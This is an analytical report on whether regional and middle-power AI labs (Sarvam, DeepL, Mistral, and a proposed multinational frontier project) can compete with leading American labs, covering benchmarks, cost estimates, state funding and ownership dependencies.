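
The fastest set-up tested needed 0.335 GPU-hours per million English tokens. At that rate, translating all 1.43 trillion input tokens would take about 480,000 GPU-hours and cost almost $1 million at $2 an hour, not counting any grading or rewriting. This is far more than the estimated cost of continued training for a 32-billion-parameter model, so a regional lab can spend more on data than on training.

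Nvidia and AI4Bharat gave away their collection, which contains 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages. Test models improved in knowledge and reasoning after further training on a mix of this collection and natural Indian text, with no measurable loss in English. Sarvam and other Indian labs can now avoid the cost of making such a collection, but Google and OpenAI can use it too. The translations can't supply facts about India that were missing from the English originals, so labs still need to get those from local books, records and people.

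### Sarvam against the general models

Sarvam trained its two main models (30 billion and 105 billion parameters) from scratch, and India's $1.14 billion national AI programme supports its work (Singh and Sengupta, *Sovereign AI*, 2025). Its published results are hard to compare with those of other Indian labs. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the labs choose different tests, and that even Sarvam reports different ones for its two models.

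Nvidia and AI4Bharat ran the larger model and several general models, including Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Super, on the same tests in Indian languages.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 96.5 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 72.5 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| MILU 1.5, questions from Indian exams | 84.4 | 87.6 | 90.1 |
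| IndicQuest-v2, facts about India | 51.2 | 61.8 | 66.4 |
| IndiVibe, usefulness in conversation | 83.0 | 77.6 | 52.2 |
| Translation from English, scored by a judge | 81.5 | 58.7 | 33.6 |
| Translation from English, overlap with a human version | 47.1 | 49.7 | 43.0 |

Gemma 4 outperforms Sarvam in most of these comparisons with less than a third of the parameters. Sarvam's weakness on facts about India is the most surprising result, since local knowledge is one of the main reasons to build an Indian model. Nvidia has an interest in Nemotron scoring well, but no obvious reason to favour Gemma over Sarvam.

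Sarvam does better in conversation, where a Gemini model graded the answers. It also has a large lead in translation when a judge scores the output, although Gemma is slightly ahead when the score depends on how closely the output matches a human translation. Both methods are flawed, because a good translation can use different words from the human version and a judge may reward a particular style. Small differences elsewhere in the table mean little, because many of the tests are translations. Native speakers checked a sample of the test items that had passed automatic review and found 27% invalid.

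The smaller Sarvam model also trails on local facts. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam 30B in all ten languages, scoring 57% to 67% against Sarvam's 33% to 49%. An older Gemma model graded the answers and may have favoured its own family, though probably not by enough to explain the gap. On the English version of the questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap closed model from 2025, led the ranking by almost 25 points.

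Closed American models also seem to handle Indian languages about as well as Sarvam does. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests whether a model can turn a question into a working database query. When the questions were in five Indian languages instead of English, Sarvam 105B's accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points, from 20% to 13%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 6.5 points and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 6.1. Gemma 3 lost 18.6, so Sarvam's training may well have helped, but OpenAI's models did about as well without specialising in India. Luna and Mini are OpenAI's cheaper models, and its flagships would probably do better.

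Speech is a better market for Sarvam, especially in smaller languages. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compares speech recognition systems by the percentage of words they get wrong. Sarvam's Saaras v3 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash tied at 14.5% in Hindi, and Gemini was slightly ahead in Bengali. In Assamese, Sarvam's error rate was 19.1% and Gemini's was 23.2%. The gap was widest in Konkani, where Sarvam got 57% of words wrong and Gemini 81%. However, the Konkani test used only 11 minutes of audio, and both error rates are too high for a usable transcript.

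Sarvam also competes with free models. IndicConformer, an openly available research model, made fewer errors than Saaras v3 in Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada and Konkani. A regional lab can therefore build a better model than Google's and still struggle to charge for it.

### Does an advantage survive the next release?

In January 2026, Google released TranslateGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra training for translation. Professional translators marked the errors in its translations, and it clearly outperformed ordinary Gemma 3 for most language pairs, according to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). Gemma 4, which is not a translation model, later outperformed TranslateGemma in Indian languages.

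Nvidia and AI4Bharat compared these models with two small Indian translation models. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, measure how closely translations from English matched human ones.

| Model | Parameters | Average, 19 Indian languages | Average, six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2 | 1 billion | 46.2 | 38.7 |
| Sarvam-Translate | 4 billion | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 41.8 | 29.9 |
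| TranslateGemma | 27 billion | 36.8 | 24.5 |

Sarvam built its translator on Gemma 3, the model family Google also used for TranslateGemma, yet Sarvam's model stayed ahead of Gemma 4. It is also about an eighth of the size, so it needs much less computing. The most likely explanation is that Sarvam had better Indian-language data, while Google spread its effort across many languages. IndicTrans2, from 2023, has kept its lead even longer.

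The two Indian models had an advantage because the test used single sentences. Nvidia and AI4Bharat themselves used Gemma 4, a general model, for whole documents in the twelve larger languages, and a specialised translator for eight of the other ten. General models have already taken over part of the translation work in the larger languages, but specialised models remain useful in the smaller ones.

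### DeepL and machine translation

DeepL, founded in Cologne in 2017, built its reputation on translating European languages better than Google did. By 2025 general models had caught up. Large language models outscored DeepL, Google Translate and Russia's Yandex on every task in that year's WMT, the main annual translation competition, according to *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 won the most comparisons in the human evaluation.

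In May 2026 DeepL announced that it would cut about 250 jobs, a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Jarek Kutylowski, said AI had advanced much faster than seemed possible a year earlier, according to Tech.eu's *German AI translation startup DeepL to axe 250 staff* (2026). Techzine's *DeepL is laying off a quarter of its workforce* reported that he presented the cuts as a choice to work in smaller teams and said the right time for such a move was "before you have to". Competition from general models is plausibly part of the reason, though DeepL hasn't said so directly.

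DeepL's revenue was still growing in its latest published accounts, rising from €55.1 million in 2022 to €156 million in 2024, according to Particle.news' *DeepL Cuts About 250 Jobs in AI-First Reorganization*. These figures predate the WMT result, so they don't show whether customers left after it. DeepL said in the summer of 2026 that more than 200,000 business teams used its products.

Companies may keep a translation service that is no longer the best because they have already approved its handling of confidential documents, loaded it with their own terminology and connected it to the software their staff use. Changing supplier means doing all of that again for a gain that many employees wouldn't notice. This helps DeepL keep its customers for a while, but it won't necessarily bring in new ones.

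DeepL is using that time to move into other products. It launched an AI agent for office work in 2025 and live speech translation for companies in April 2026, according to heise's *Cologne AI translator DeepL lays off a quarter of its workforce*. DeepL (2026) announced Aure v2, its fastest speech translation model so far, on 26 November. Live speech suits a specialist better than documents do, because listeners notice every second of delay and a large general model is often slower. But DeepL's office agent puts it in direct competition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

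Dedicated translation systems still lead in many languages with little training text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) compared systems on text that matters in a public emergency. Google Translate had the highest scores for most languages, and GPT-4o and Claude had the lowest. The newer GPT-5.4 did best when translating into Burmese and Kinyarwanda, so dedicated systems are already losing their lead in some languages. Google Translate's success offers little reassurance to an independent lab, because Google can use the same translation data to improve Gemini.

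The best systems still make basic translation mistakes. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages. One is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word for "nurses" in Czech. To avoid the error, a system has to infer from the rest of the sentence that the nurses are men. General models are likely to get better at this as their reasoning improves, so a specialist can't count on such mistakes to keep its customers.

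### Images and speech

Black Forest Labs, based in Freiburg, Germany, makes the FLUX image models. Elon Musk's xAI used FLUX in its Grok chatbot from August 2024 but replaced it with its own model that December. OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, and Google released a similar Gemini model in August. These models let users ask for changes to an image in ordinary conversation, which had been awkward with a separate image model.

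Investors still valued Black Forest Labs at $3.25 billion in December 2025, when it raised $300 million. It sells to software companies that want a fast image model without depending entirely on Google or OpenAI. Designers can also adapt its open-weight versions to their own style. Adobe offers FLUX alongside Google's model in Photoshop, which gives Black Forest Labs access to Photoshop's many users, but they can switch to Google's model in seconds.

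ElevenLabs, which two Polish founders started in 2022, has built a larger business in synthetic speech. Its annual recurring revenue passed $330 million at the end of 2025, not far below Mistral's $400 million a month later. OpenAI and Google both sold speech models by then, but ElevenLabs kept growing.

ElevenLabs licenses voices from its library and sells complete phone agents as well as speech. An agent has to answer within a fraction of a second, connect to a company's booking system and hand difficult calls to a person. A customer that has set all this up won't change supplier for a slightly more natural voice. Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive of ElevenLabs, said in October 2025 that audio models would become commodities within a few years, which helps explain why ElevenLabs puts so much work into the products around them.

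### When a niche lasts

Some markets are too small for the leaders to pursue but large enough for a regional lab. Suppose a lab employs 40 people at $100,000 a year each and spends $500,000 a year on computing to adapt new open-weight models. Annual sales of $5 million would cover its costs, while OpenAI and Anthropic together earned that much about every 25 minutes in August 2026.

Leading labs can still take such a market unintentionally by improving their general models, as when Gemma 4 overtook TranslateGemma. A specialist lab can keep its niche only if it has something that better general models lack, and can add it to each new base model for less than customers will pay for the difference. Unusual data or a product that customers have built into their daily work can meet that condition, but extra training on text anyone can download probably can't. If customers will pay for Konkani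 products, a lab with thousands of hours of Konkani recordings is in a stronger position than one that sells a Hindi chatbot.

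## Competing at the full frontier

Sarvam and DeepL have to stay ahead of general models that improve every few months, and Mistral and Cohere have to find customers who will accept a weaker model. A lab that matched the leaders would have neither problem. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) lays out a plan for doing so. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, published it in June, within days of the American order that cut off Fable 5. He doubts that any government will carry out the plan, and expects some readers to take it as a blueprint and others as proof that the idea is hopeless.

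### The $500 billion estimate

Under the plan, several governments would provide most of the funding for a single project using the same methods as the American labs. Leicht rounds the cost to $500 billion over four years. His itemized costs total $486 billion to $511 billion.

| Item | Cost over four years | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
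| Political compensation | $80 billion | Energy subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, money for people who lose out |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people |
| Interim computing | $25 billion | Rented chips and public supercomputers |
| Existing labs | $25 billion | Roughly half of the companies building models in these countries |
| Grid and power stations | $10 billion | New generating capacity and connections |
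| Electricity | $3 billion | Running the data centres |
| Foreign coding agents | $3 billion | Access for the first 18 months |

Leicht bases his estimate of the compute needed on what one major American lab has already scheduled. The project he proposes would have few customers at first and so need less compute for inference, but he expects it to use more for experiments. While the data centres are under construction, governments would take over public supercomputers from academic researchers and rent whatever else they could find. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for one of xAI's clusters, and at that price $25 billion would rent a similar one for 20 months.

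The project would have to hire most of its staff from American labs to acquire those labs' unpublished methods. It could not offer shares with much chance of becoming valuable, so it would pay cash. Seven founders would share $2.5 billion, and another $10 billion would compensate recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving. Leicht warns that this way of acquiring knowledge may soon stop working, because the labs increasingly keep their research teams apart and give more of the work to AI agents.

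### Checking the largest items

At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 5–6 gigawatts of data centres would cost $190 billion to $228 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion raises the upper end to nearly $240 billion. Leicht's estimate is some 15% to 60% higher than these totals. He adds a premium because the project would have little experience of building data centres and would be buying chips after others had reserved much of the supply.

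It is harder to judge whether 3 million chips would be enough. If OpenAI spends half of its planned $600 billion of computing on R&D, as in 2025, that is about $300 billion, which fits Leicht's figure well. But 60% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments would be $540 billion, although its contracts may run for longer than four years. A project that started today would probably need more computing than Leicht assumed in June.

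The staff budget looks generous. Leicht wants 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year, which comes to $3 billion to $4.8 billion over four years, but he budgets $10 billion for them. The $40 billion for 3,000 other technical staff is $3.3 million per person per year. Paying them an average of $1 million a year would save $28 billion, though the project might then lose many of the people it wanted to American labs that pay partly in valuable shares.

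Some of the smaller budget items are too low. The finished data centres would use about 48 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost $3.9 billion at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the $3 billion for electricity would not cover a full year. The $25 billion for buying existing labs is also out of date. Mistral and Cohere were each valued at about that much in the autumn, so the project could now buy only one of them.

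Coding agents may cost more too. If the staff used them as heavily as OpenAI's researchers did in August 2026, 18 months of use would cost roughly $1.5 billion at list prices. That leaves room in the budget for usage to double only once, and usage at OpenAI was recently doubling about every month. Access may be a bigger obstacle than price, because Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

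The $80 billion for political compensation is a guess, and no similar project exists to compare it with. Leicht points out that governments spent far more protecting their economies during Covid and the energy crisis, and that they might make some of these payments anyway.

Without the political compensation and with the lower figures for chips and salaries, the total falls to about $290 billion. With computing on the scale of Anthropic's commitments, it would be well over $700 billion. Leicht's $500 billion is therefore a reasonable middle estimate. Spread over four years, it would be $125 billion a year, or about half a percent of the combined yearly output of the EU, Canada and Australia.

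The costs would continue after the fourth year. If the chips last five years, replacing them would cost $55 billion to $60 billion a year, and Leicht thinks a frontier model stays useful for only about three months before the leaders surpass it. The project would need sales comparable to Anthropic's or a permanent subsidy.

Money might also not be enough to reach the frontier. Leicht cites xAI, which now rents out computing to Anthropic, and Meta, whose AI lab has suffered from internal conflict. Both companies had far more money than any lab outside the United States and China. A government project would have to do better than they did with less experience.

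### The coalition and its protection

No middle power could pay for this alone, and a single country would also find it hard to resist American pressure. Leicht thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but thinks they rely too heavily on American security guarantees to be dependable partners. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting a vote.

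The US government would have good reason to break up such a group, for example by offering one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht therefore proposes that members irrevocably hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. Governments would own the lab, much as European states backed Airbus, and a member that left early would lose its share.

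The lab would work like a private company. Its founders would control the research, and each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with them. The founders would absorb people from Mistral, Cohere and other companies but discard the companies' structures. Leicht thinks the best researchers would not join an organisation that looked like a continuation of labs that had failed to reach the frontier.

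The project's weakest point would be its dependence on Nvidia chips, because the American government could stop their export. Leicht proposes a counter-threat he calls the coercion shield. If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold things that American AI companies need, including the machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML, that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia would suffer directly, so it would have a strong reason to lobby Washington on the project's behalf.

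The threat would be stronger with South Korea's memory chips, but Leicht expects South Korea, among others, to stay out. *Against Comparative Advantage*, from the newsletter Features and Targets, adds that a country can use such a chokepoint only if it can endure American retaliation, including in other areas such as defence. Few European governments could be confident of that while they rely on American troops and weapons. Leicht himself calls the shield a very risky bet, partly because the coalition could no longer use the same leverage to negotiate access to American models.

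If the first data centres opened on time, Leicht would expect the lab to produce a model within months that was a few months behind the frontier, and perhaps a frontier model two years after launch. By then voters might have turned against AI, and some governments might have changed. The lab would also need customers, and he suggests that members might have to push their own companies towards its models. That would hurt those companies if the models were worse than American ones.

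He predicts that governments will not try, because they would have to stake their public finances on a technical bet that many ministers still consider speculative. He expects them to seek access agreements with the United States instead.

### What governments have funded

The state programmes announced so far are much smaller than this plan. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland will pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed €800 million over five years to the non-profit project, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research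 lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news report, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million GPU-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or 0.4% of the number in Leicht's plan. Mistral's final run for Large 4 took about 5.5 million GPU-hours. If a final run uses 10% to 20% of a model's total R&D compute, EFAI could develop two to four such models a year, but it plans to study new designs instead.

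The EU is offering more money for buildings and chips. In July it invited companies to bid for seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) says that only about €1 billion is committed.

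Even the full €30 billion may be too little. Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt implies that each chip, including its share of the data centre, would cost about $76,000, so the money would pay for about 450,000 of the planned 700,000 chips. The chips would also be spread over seven sites and many users. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Elon Musk's AI company already has about 550,000 chips at a single American site.

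The EU is considering a further €50 billion fund to invest in AI and quantum technology, according to a Financial Times report cited in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026). The entire fund would cover about 11% of the cost of Leicht's project.

South Korea has tried to get close to the frontier through a competition that began with five teams in June 2025 and aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August 2026 the government kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and eliminated the start-up Motif. Yet Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

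The scoring system helps explain this. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, experts' judgments for 35 and users' ratings for 25, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 4.0 points on benchmarks, 2.4 on experts' judgments and 5.0 on users' ratings, so a team could lead on benchmarks and still finish last. This system is sensible for choosing a model for Korean companies and ministries, but it is a poor way to find the team most likely to reach the frontier.

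All four teams fell well short of the target. The best closed model had scored 60 on the version of the index in use in July. If the Korean scores come from the same version, Motif reached 78% of that score and the three surviving teams reached between 52% and 62%.

The government now plans to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027, a month after it expects to choose two finalists in the existing competition. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports a budget of 4.7 trillion won, roughly $3.3 billion, for the new programme. That is more than EFAI has, but less than 1% of Leicht's estimate.

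Germany has a Sovereign Open Source Foundation Model Initiative. Japan has a National Foundation Model Initiative, which SoftBank, Sony and Honda support. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's approach as a targeted fallback alongside continued use of foreign technology, so its aim is more modest than that of South Korea's new programme.

The United Arab Emirates comes closest to spending the sums Leicht has in mind. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, so a rich state can find money on this scale. But the UAE accepted export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American chips, and its spending has not made it independent in the way Leicht means.

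### Leicht's dilemma

A government that can't afford the full project might settle for a fast-follower that stays some months behind. Leicht thinks this would be a mistake, for reasons that fit into four steps:

1. The most capable AI gives whoever controls it a decisive economic and military advantage over those with the next best.
2. The United States may or may not keep selling that AI to its allies.
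3. If it stops, a follower's model will be too weak to protect them.
4. If it continues, the allies can import the best model for less than it costs to build a worse one.

Either way, the follower is a poor investment. The argument shows only that a follower is a bad substitute for a frontier lab, not that a government should build one.

The first step is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A ministry that uses a model to summarise documents gains little from having the very best one. In cyber defence, being some months behind could mean lacking a capability altogether. Kimi K3, for example, did far worse than the best closed models on flaws in Chrome.

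The third step relies on followers learning from the leaders' products. They would lose that chance if the US government reserved the best models for its own agencies and a few trusted companies, while the leaders kept using those models to speed up their own research. A lab that had been six months behind could then fall further behind every year.

Leicht acknowledges that followers slightly weaken the American companies' bargaining position and let customers train a model on private data without sharing that data with a foreign supplier. He would encourage followers through ordinary economic policy, but would not build a national project around one.

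### Access by degrees

His dilemma is strongest if access is either fully open or fully closed, but in practice it can be anything in between. Features and Targets compares AI with the F-35 fighter, whose foreign buyers get different levels of access depending on their alliances and investment. OpenAI already sells its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind only to approved customers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Japan's government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. A supplier can also give some customers slower answers or fewer tokens.

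A follower would help if the United States rationed speed or volume, because customers could move their ordinary work to the follower and save their American allowance for the hardest tasks. It would help much less if the United States withheld a specific skill, such as finding software flaws, since the follower would probably lack that skill too.

Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a matter of degree in a formal model of how a government should divide its budget. They assume that spending has diminishing returns. For data, computing and local values, the capacity a country gets from spending *x* is

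capacity = 1 − e^(−*ax*)

where *a* measures how well the country turns money into results. Control over models follows the same curve, plus a bonus for countries that have both data and computing. If *x* is in billions of dollars and *a* is 0.01, the first $50 billion buys 39% of full capacity, and $500 billion buys 99%. A government with $50 billion should then clearly spend it.

Leicht implicitly assumes a different curve, which stays near zero until a country reaches the frontier and then jumps. Neither curve is based on measurements. Singh and Sengupta's is probably more accurate for office work, and Leicht's for cyber defence and other contests where an opponent has the better model.

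### Fallbacks, bargaining and insurance

A fallback can be useful even if nobody switches to it. Suppose access to an American frontier model is worth $100 billion a year to a group of countries. With no alternative, they would give up almost that much, in money or political concessions, to avoid losing it. If they had a weaker model worth $60 billion, they would give up at most $40 billion. *Features and Targets* makes this case for state-backed labs, which would build open models as a permanent fallback while access to American models remained the priority.

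But Chinese labs already provide a free fallback. If a domestic lab's model would be worth $60 billion to those countries and an open Chinese model is worth $50 billion, having their own lab improves their position by only $10 billion. A domestic lab adds more for armed forces and intelligence agencies, which can't rule out a hidden backdoor in a Chinese model. It would also add more if Chinese labs stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

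Many national projects build specialised systems on another developer's model, as Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN did when it built its Arabic models on Meta's Llama 2. These projects are at risk because the original developer can refuse to release the next version. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed, partly because it had triggered the company's internal safety limits. A state-backed lab could guarantee its country's industries a new base model every year and spare each of them the cost of building one.

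Governments also have to decide before they know whether access will stay open. Leicht treats each case as certain, but the decision is more like buying insurance. Suppose a follower costs $1 billion a year and the chance of a serious cut-off is 10% a year. The follower pays for itself if it would prevent more than $10 billion of losses in the year of the cut-off, about 0.05% of the EU's annual output. The follower's annual cost is 0.2% of the cost of Leicht's project.

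In a reader discussion, Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, defended staying "several tiers behind" as a way to keep some options when uncertainty is high. One reader, who had co-authored a proposal for a European "CERN for AI", no longer supported a publicly funded attempt to compete directly at the frontier. That reader also distrusted strategies based on open models, because independent tests had found Chinese models weaker than their developers reported.

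There is therefore still a case for a modest follower despite Leicht's dilemma, as long as the follower is cheap and governments don't expect it to replace a frontier model in an emergency.

### The steel analogy

Many economists would still advise middle powers to leave model-building to countries that are better at it. Features and Targets counters this advice with the history of POSCO, South Korea's first large integrated steelworks. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to favour machinery over steel. The country had no iron ore, little capital and a small home market, and neighbouring Japan had Nippon Steel, the world's most efficient producer. The US Export-Import Bank then declined to lend to the project.

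South Korea built the steelworks anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. Four years later its costs were below Nippon Steel's and two-thirds lower than US Steel's. US Steel soon asked POSCO to help modernise a plant in California. In 1991 the World Bank acknowledged that it had not expected South Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage.

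POSCO's story shows that a country's present strengths are a poor guide to what it can learn to do. But the company had help that a frontier AI lab would lack. Japanese steelmakers supplied technology and training, and Japanese reparations helped pay for the first plant. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their training methods. South Korea could also buy ore from several countries, whereas the most advanced AI chips come mainly from one American company.

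Steelmaking also changed slowly. A blast furnace can run for decades, so POSCO had years to learn how to use the same equipment better, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months. Steel of adequate quality sells at the world price even if its maker is not the most advanced, so POSCO could grow by producing ordinary steel cheaply. That strategy is closer to DeepSeek's or Mistral's than to Leicht's project. Features and Targets recommends following in this way and advises against competing at the frontier.

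One success is also weak evidence for a general policy. Nigeria began building the Ajaokuta steelworks in 1979, spent billions of dollars on it and never got it into full production. A fair test would compare all the countries that tried to build a steel industry against expert advice, including those that failed.

### Using AI instead of building it

Leicht and his critics mostly argue about which model a country should build. Others think the larger gains come from using AI, and that neither a frontier lab nor a follower therefore deserves much public money. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues argue in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) that governments focus too much on chips, cloud services and models. They expect much of the lasting advantage to come from areas like industrial equipment, networks and connected devices.

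If several companies sell models of similar quality, their customers can push prices down and keep most of the benefit. A reader of Silicon Continent concluded from this that Europe should not compete at the frontier and should encourage companies that build on OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. So far, though, the leading labs seem to keep a good share of the gains. Serving customers probably costs Anthropic only about a quarter of its revenue.

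Adoption is also affordable for small countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run open models for its most sensitive work on its own machines for between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and testing models independently and training specialists would cost tens of millions a year. A country could do all of this for about a thousandth of Leicht's budget.

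China is the usual example of an adoption strategy, but its experience supports combining adoption with a domestic fast-follower more than it supports adoption alone. Its government wants AI agents, devices and applications to reach more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, although these targets are too vague to measure properly. Chinese companies can adopt AI so confidently because Chinese labs supply strong, cheap models. Goujon and colleagues also point out that China has not given up on the frontier, and that its labs say a shortage of computing power is their main obstacle.

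For most countries, adoption should still come first, because a model brings little benefit until companies and public services know how to use it. These skills also make a country less vulnerable, since an organisation that has tested several models can switch between them. But adoption doesn't remove the risk of losing access, and a country that uses AI in more of its economy has more to lose if that happens.

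### Betting on a different method

A small lab could also look for a way to build AI that makes the leaders' computing budgets matter less. AMI Labs, which Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun founded in Paris, works on world models. These learn to predict how a situation will change when someone acts on it, rather than the next token in a text. In Montreal, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero is developing a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

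AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. EFAI also plans to study new designs, including models of the physical world, so some European public money is now funding the same kind of speculative research.

To convince a finance ministry, such a lab would first have to beat language models at work customers pay for, on tests it did not choose. It would also have to show that its system keeps improving with ten or a hundred times more computing, because many methods look promising in small experiments and then stop improving. EFAI's computing time is equivalent to about 1/260 of the chips in Leicht's plan, so over the same number of hours it would need a method roughly 260 times as efficient to achieve as much.

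Leicht considers these labs worthwhile long shots, but thinks a rich developer with many good researchers is more likely to find the new method first. If a small lab did find it, the leading labs could hire away some of its staff or learn from its publications, then run the method on far more chips. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention in much this way, and DeepSeek could not stop it.

AMI Labs could protect itself for a while by keeping its methods secret or by collecting robot and factory data that its rivals could not easily get. EFAI will find that harder if it publishes its research openly, as planned. LawZero has less reason to worry about being copied, because its purpose is to make AI safer and a leading lab that used its method would help it do that.

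## Whether a lab can stay independent

A small lab that finds a better method or wins loyal customers can still lose control over how it uses that advantage. Some labs lose control in a single sale, while others sign a series of contracts for money, chips and customers until they need someone else's consent for most large decisions.

### Five ways to lose control

An investor can have a lot of power with far less than half of the votes. People who buy shares in a private company often ask for a board seat and the right to veto certain decisions, such as selling the company or issuing new shares. With such a veto, an investor who owns 5% can block a merger that everyone else wants. Investors also gain power when the lab runs short of money. A lab that loses $30 million a month and has $180 million in the bank has six months to find a new backer, who can use that deadline to demand more control.

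When a lab rents chips, their owner sets the price and decides which customers get priority. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out chips and also develop AI models, so the owner may be a rival. A lab with its own data centres avoids this problem but still has to buy the chips, usually from Nvidia, and American law limits where Nvidia may ship them. Switching to another make of chip takes months of engineering, because labs tune their training software to the hardware.

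Large customers can redirect a lab's work. A bank that provides 30% of revenue can ask for features that nobody else wants, and the lab may have to take researchers off its next general model to build them.

Many labs also rely on other developers' models. A lab that adapts someone else's base model needs that developer to release the next one, and a lab that trains on a closed model's outputs needs continued access to it. Coding agents are a newer dependence. If a lab's engineers write most of their code with Claude or GPT, an order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June would slow the lab's research.

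Finally, governments can limit a lab's independence by law. Its home state can restrict what it releases and who may buy the lab, while foreign states can cut off its supply of chips or close their markets to it. These limits are harder to escape than a difficult supplier, which a lab can replace.

These dependencies are more dangerous when several involve the same partner. A lab can refuse a small shareholder's request much more easily if that shareholder doesn't also run its servers.

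### Who owns Mistral

Samsung Electronics led Mistral's September 2026 round with the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up this fund of roughly €5 billion so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch chip-machine maker ASML led the previous round in September 2025, paying €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. Mistral also lists Nvidia, the French public bank Bpifrance and American funds such as a16z, General Catalyst and Lightspeed among its investors.

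None of the new investors is close to control. The round raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, so its investors together bought about 14% of the company. ASML, which already owned 11%, bought more shares in the round. Without them, its stake would have shrunk to about 9.5%. A buyer from outside Europe would also need the French government's approval to hold more than 25% of the votes, because France treats AI as a critical technology.

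The venture funds exert pressure more slowly. They usually have to return money to their own investors within about ten years, so Mistral will probably have to list on the stock market or find a buyer by the early 2030s. The highest bidder might well be an American technology company, and the French government would then have to decide whether to block the sale.

Nvidia's stake in Mistral matters less than its chips, which Mistral would need even if Nvidia owned no part of it. ASML is both a shareholder and a customer, so it could try to steer Mistral towards manufacturing. That would do little harm for now because Mistral already wants industrial customers.

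Governments have some influence too. French and German ministers are to chair the board that steers Mistral and SAP's joint work for the two countries' administrations, according to BMDS, the German digital ministry. This gives them a say over those projects, but not over Mistral's research or releases.

### Does selling computing pay for research?

In February 2024 Microsoft bought a small stake in Mistral and supplied it with computing power for training. Microsoft now buys computing capacity from Mistral, which has built its own data centres. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from banks to equip a site south of Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. Mistral hosts other companies' models alongside its own.

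Suppose Mistral rents out 10,000 chips and finds customers for 90% of the hours. At the earlier estimates of $3 to $5 an hour in rent and $2 an hour in costs, the yearly accounts would look like this:

| | At $3 an hour | At $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $237 million | $394 million |
| Cost of owning and running the chips | $175 million | $175 million |
| Interest at 8% on $760 million | $61 million | $61 million |
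| Left over, before staff | About zero | $158 million |

Mistral probably used $70 million to $280 million worth of computing to develop Large 4. The rent might therefore pay for one such model in a good year, but it would pay for no research in a bad one.

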